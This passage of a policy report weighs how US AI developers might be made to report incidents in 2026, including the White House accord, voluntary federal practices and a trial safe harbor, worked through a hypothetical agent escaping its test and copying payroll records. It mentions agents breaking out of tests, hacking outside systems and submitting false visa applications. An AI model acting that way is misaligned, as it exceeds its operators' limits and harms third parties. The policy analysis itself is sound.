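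### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that asks each company for four layers of checks: controls on its models, an internal team to make sure they work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

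The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The board committees would also "aim" to meet by the end of January.

None of these dated commitments requires developers to tell outsiders about an incident. In the payroll case, if the auditor found the copied records and told the board committee, the developer would have kept to the accord even if the payroll firm still knew nothing. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that developers can also limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. It also says the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor whether the companies keep their commitments.

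### A duty without a law

In the second week of October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications to the State Department, a new White House task force warned AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. The warning was the first action of the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's new name for AI. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the task force described reporting and repair as a mandatory national-security duty and expected companies to cooperate with state and federal police. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's leaders as writing that late notice "will not be tolerated".

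Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But the task force didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays a report by Axios, mentions no penalty or way of checking compliance.

The warning doesn't seem to have had a legal basis either. The task force is a group of advisers that Trump had set up days earlier to coordinate federal policy. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but normally only Congress, or a regulation it has authorised, can impose a duty on private companies. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan. MeriTalk (2026) reports that two days later its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national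 intelligence, gave the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the warning had not already made reporting mandatory.

A threat can work without a law behind it. Clayton said that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible for it, and existing laws on computer crime or unsafe products might support him in some cases. A company that sells to the government may also comply rather than risk the consequences. But a bolder company can ignore an unspecified penalty. Even a company that wants to report honestly can't tell whether it must report cases where a filter stopped an agent.

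Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, has the job of building a reporting system that would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 4 November, he promised that "in the next week or two" the task force would publish the laws that already apply to AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He wanted to reassure the public before "535 legislators" wrote something that could "kill the industry". On 12 November, he again spoke of progress on reporting standards. CNA's summary of the December meeting covers audits, internal controls and cryptography, but no reporting protocol.

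Congress could supply the missing legal basis. One Senate bill would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act, as described in the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, would combine incident reporting with independent audits but override state law in three areas. Passing a law doesn't settle what companies must report, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 2022 law on cyber incidents still had no agreed definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

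### The practices of 16 October

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October are much more precise. They are meant for organisations that train and test the most capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Most of the summer's break-ins came from this kind of work.

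The agencies define a control incident as an agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The Vanguard USA adds that the limits can be "explicit or implicit", so the payroll agent would have caused a control incident even if nobody had written down that it must stay inside the test. The practices also cover near misses, which would presumably include an attempt to leave the test that a filter blocked. But reporting is voluntary, so each company decides how many blocked attempts are worth mentioning.

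Companies are supposed to share both kinds of event with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests AI models for the government, and with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Legally required cyber incident reports still go to CISA. The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Like the similar phrase in the SAFE draft, "where appropriate" lets companies decide not to publish at all. The Vanguard USA's summary of the reporting stage lists the agencies and the public as recipients but not the affected party, who usually needs the news first.

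The advice on evidence is better. After an incident, a company should preserve the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation needs them. In the payroll case, somebody could then repeat Saturday's test instead of relying on the logs and the developer's explanation of them. Before restarting the agent, the company should also check that its monitors and shutdown controls work.

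A developer that follows all ten practices will have written a record of its mistakes and sent it to two federal offices, but the practices do not protect the developer from a regulator who later reads that record.

### Relief for whom?

The task force discussed that problem on 12 November, but accounts of what it decided differ. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, treats two subjects separately. Michael spoke about standards for AI developers' incident reports. Officials also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical services could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

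The next day the task force said in a statement that the old standards for regulatory action after a cyber incident might be out of date, and that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on reporting. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, reads this as at least 12 months of leniency for organisations hit by AI-powered attacks. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, also describes companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

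Bloomberg gave a different account, relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. In it, an unnamed official said that agencies should limit liability for the next 12 months to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Bloomberg saw this as a change from the administration's earlier willingness to punish companies that build unsafe products.

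In the payroll case, Uren's reading would protect the payroll firm, which the agent attacked, while Bloomberg's would protect the developer, which ran the agent. Uren's is better supported because the statement refers to organisations that had reasonable protections "only a short time ago", which describes victims. But a developer might still claim to be the victim of its own agent, since OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face. Regulators could prevent this by excluding whoever was operating the agent from liability relief.

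There are good arguments for leniency towards victims. Uren thinks it would be perverse to punish an organisation for security settings that were good enough last year, though he would rather see policies that push organisations to adapt, such as more freedom to experiment with AI in their defences. Leniency would also make it harder for developers to hide their part in an incident, because the payroll firm is more likely to announce the break-in, as Hugging Face did, if it doesn't fear a fine for its own weak security.

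But the relief is narrow. The task force can encourage federal regulators to hold back, but each agency decides how to use its powers, and Uren still called the leniency "suggested" a week after the statement. The leniency concerns regulatory action, so it wouldn't stop the 3,000 people in the payroll records from suing. It also wouldn't bind a state attorney general. Protecting companies from either would take legislation, and even the existing federal protection for companies that share information about threats was due to expire in December.

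Whether the advice changes anyone's behaviour would depend on who qualifies for leniency and how long it lasts. If victims get leniency whether or not they reported the attack, a company that hid one and was found out can ask for the same treatment as a company that came forward. A company that reports in March 2027 also needs to know whether a regulator may fine it for that incident in 2028, after the 12 months end. A promise that covers every incident reported during the period would be worth much more than a promise not to bring cases until the period ends.

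### The case for protecting developers

A safe harbor for developers would go further than leniency for victims. GovAI recommends trying one to encourage candid and early reports. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that companies will hesitate to give Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, details of weaknesses and of their models' behaviour if this exposes them to liability, antitrust trouble or reputational damage. A safe harbor can address the liability and antitrust risks, but it can't stop customers from leaving.

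The strongest reason for trying liability relief is that the alternatives were weak in 2026. The developers' worst failures happened in tests that few outsiders could see. A federal office that hears about them within days can warn the affected party and other developers, even if it collects no fine. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold draws a different conclusion from the same incidents. He said at a panel discussion that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and, according to LawAI, called for mandatory ones. A law can do both by requiring a report and reducing the fine for companies that send it promptly.

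In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill that would shield AI developers from many lawsuits over their software's mistakes if they published how their models work. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, the bill didn't protect reckless developers, and it left doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for advice they gave with an AI's help. That bargain suits a lawyer who chose to use the model and could read about it first, but not the payroll firm, which never chose to deal with the agent.

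### What protection could cost

Any safe harbor excuses some carelessness and so weakens the developer's reason to prevent incidents. Victims may also lose out, because a company could argue that everything it gave the government is confidential, including logs that would prove the victims' case. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) regard the right to sue as essential because it lets injured people hold AI companies to account themselves. This right matters more when regulators have few staff or little will to act.

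A safe harbor may also waive fines in exchange for information that the government would have got anyway. Suppose ten developers each have an incident. In six cases the affected party has noticed something, so there is a 90% chance that the incident comes out even if the developer doesn't report it. In the other four, nobody outside the developer knows, and the chance is 5%. Any incident that becomes known costs the developer $3 million in lost business, plus a $20 million fine unless the developer reported it under the safe harbor. There is no extra penalty for concealment.

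| | Six incidents that outsiders have noticed | Four that nobody has noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of silence | $20.7 million | $1.15 million |
| Cost of reporting without a safe harbor | $23 million | $23 million |
| Cost of reporting with one | $3 million | $3 million |
| What the safe harbor changes | All six developers report | Nothing |

The government gets six reports under the safe harbor, but it would have learned of 5.4 of those incidents on average without it. In exchange for the other 0.6, it gives up about $108 million in expected fines, and it still doesn't learn about the four hidden incidents.

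Audits would change this. Suppose an outside auditor reads each developer's logs, has a 30% chance of finding a hidden incident and must report it to the government. The chance of discovery in the four hidden cases would rise from 5% to about 34%, bringing the average cost of silence to about $7.7 million. With the safe harbor, reporting would cost $3 million, so these developers would report too. Without it, reporting would cost $23 million, so they would stay silent despite the audits. The audits and the safe harbor therefore work much better together than either does alone. The accord already promises the auditors, but they report to the company's board.

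### Conditions for a trial

A safe harbor with strict conditions could avoid the worst of these costs. In the payroll case, they might look like this:

| Condition | What the developer must do | What would end its protection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filing | Send a first report within 72 hours of Monday morning | Waiting until the payroll firm or a journalist asks |
| Notice to victims | Call the payroll firm on Monday, and help it warn the 3,000 people | Telling only the government |
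| Preserved evidence | Keep the logs, the model and the test environment | Deleting any of them after the discovery |
| No recklessness | Explain why the filter was off | A manager knew it was off and ran the test anyway |
| A complete account | Include the filter and the 36-hour delay | Knowingly leaving either out |

The timing rule covers incidents that are about to come out anyway. Once an outsider has asked the developer about the break-in, the developer should get at most a small reduction in liability. It would still have to file any report the law requires.

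Recklessness is harder to judge. An engineer who forgets to switch a filter back on is careless, and a manager who ignores two warnings about it is reckless, but many cases will fall in between. One useful test is whether the company has reported the same failure before. A company that promised in January to check every filter before a test shouldn't get the protection again if an agent gets out through another forgotten filter in June. This is fairer than the pilots' five-year rule to a company that runs tests every day, because an unrelated mistake wouldn't count against it.

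To keep victims' rights intact, the safe harbor should waive the government's fines but not the payroll firm's claim for compensation. As in Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal for data breaches, the report itself could stay out of court while the firm gets the logs. The offer would then attract fewer developers, because some worry more about lawsuits than fines and would stay silent. That is probably acceptable, because a broader waiver would take compensation away from people who had no part in the bargain.

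A developer that discovers in the third week that it left something out will be tempted to hide the omission if correcting the report means losing the whole safe harbor. Corrections should therefore carry no penalty, provided that the developer makes them before someone else finds the gap. If the developer knew about the switched-off filter from the start and said nothing, it should lose the protection for the entire incident.

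A trial also needs an end date, after which somebody decides whether it worked. The number of reports is a poor measure, as the six reports in the example show. Better measures are the number of reports about incidents that no outsider had noticed, and how long developers took to warn victims before and during the trial. If nearly every report after a year or two concerns an incident a victim already knew about, the government should end the scheme or add audits. Companies that reported during the trial would keep their protection, because otherwise nobody would report in the last few months.

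A single agency could run a small version of this by promising to reduce its own fines. Only legislation could give a developer the same assurance from every federal agency, and states would still have to decide whether to reduce theirs.

### Who would read the reports

Even a well-designed safe harbor depends on trust in the office that receives the reports. Companies have to believe it will keep its promises about how reports can be used against them, and the public has to believe it won't hide what it learns.

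Companies have some reason to worry about the Super Intelligence Force. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is one of its four leaders and attended the November meeting. According to Shorouk News, days after the accord the FTC had prepared for legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products. *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026) also mentions FTC scrutiny of Anthropic. A developer that reports an incident to the task force would therefore be reporting it to someone who could take the company to court. The Federal Aviation Administration had the same problem in 1975 and solved it by having NASA receive pilots' reports.

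The Justice Department created its own AI task force by a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, the task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Prosecutors should be able to pursue a developer that commits a crime, whether or not it filed a report. But unless a written rule sets out what the two task forces may share, a careful lawyer will assume that a report to one can reach the other. The department is also due to write guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, and could use it to specify how much credit a company gets for reporting promptly.

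CAISSI, the testing center at NIST, has no such conflict and looks like the natural recipient. But two former officials told the Associated Press in November that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Others fear officials could soften its findings to please the industry. That fear is more serious for incident reports than for model tests, because outsiders can test a released model themselves but can't look for an incident they have never heard of.

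In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported that CISA, which has the most experience with cyber incident reports, was missing from the White House's new AI security project in early October. CISA did help publish the practices less than two weeks later.

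On 2 December, CISA, the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies didn't name the affected systems. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and urged organisations to upgrade. This seems a sensible way to warn people without helping attackers. But the companies that made the discoveries also took part in assessing the danger, so readers have to trust both them and the agencies.

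That trust would be easier to give if the recipient had no power to punish, didn't answer to the White House and had to publish figures on a fixed schedule. Those figures should cover late reports and affected parties who weren't notified, and an outsider should check them. Congress could set up such an office within CAISSI, but it would need a permanent director, a larger budget and a law that keeps the reports from the FTC and the Justice Department except in cases of crime or recklessness.
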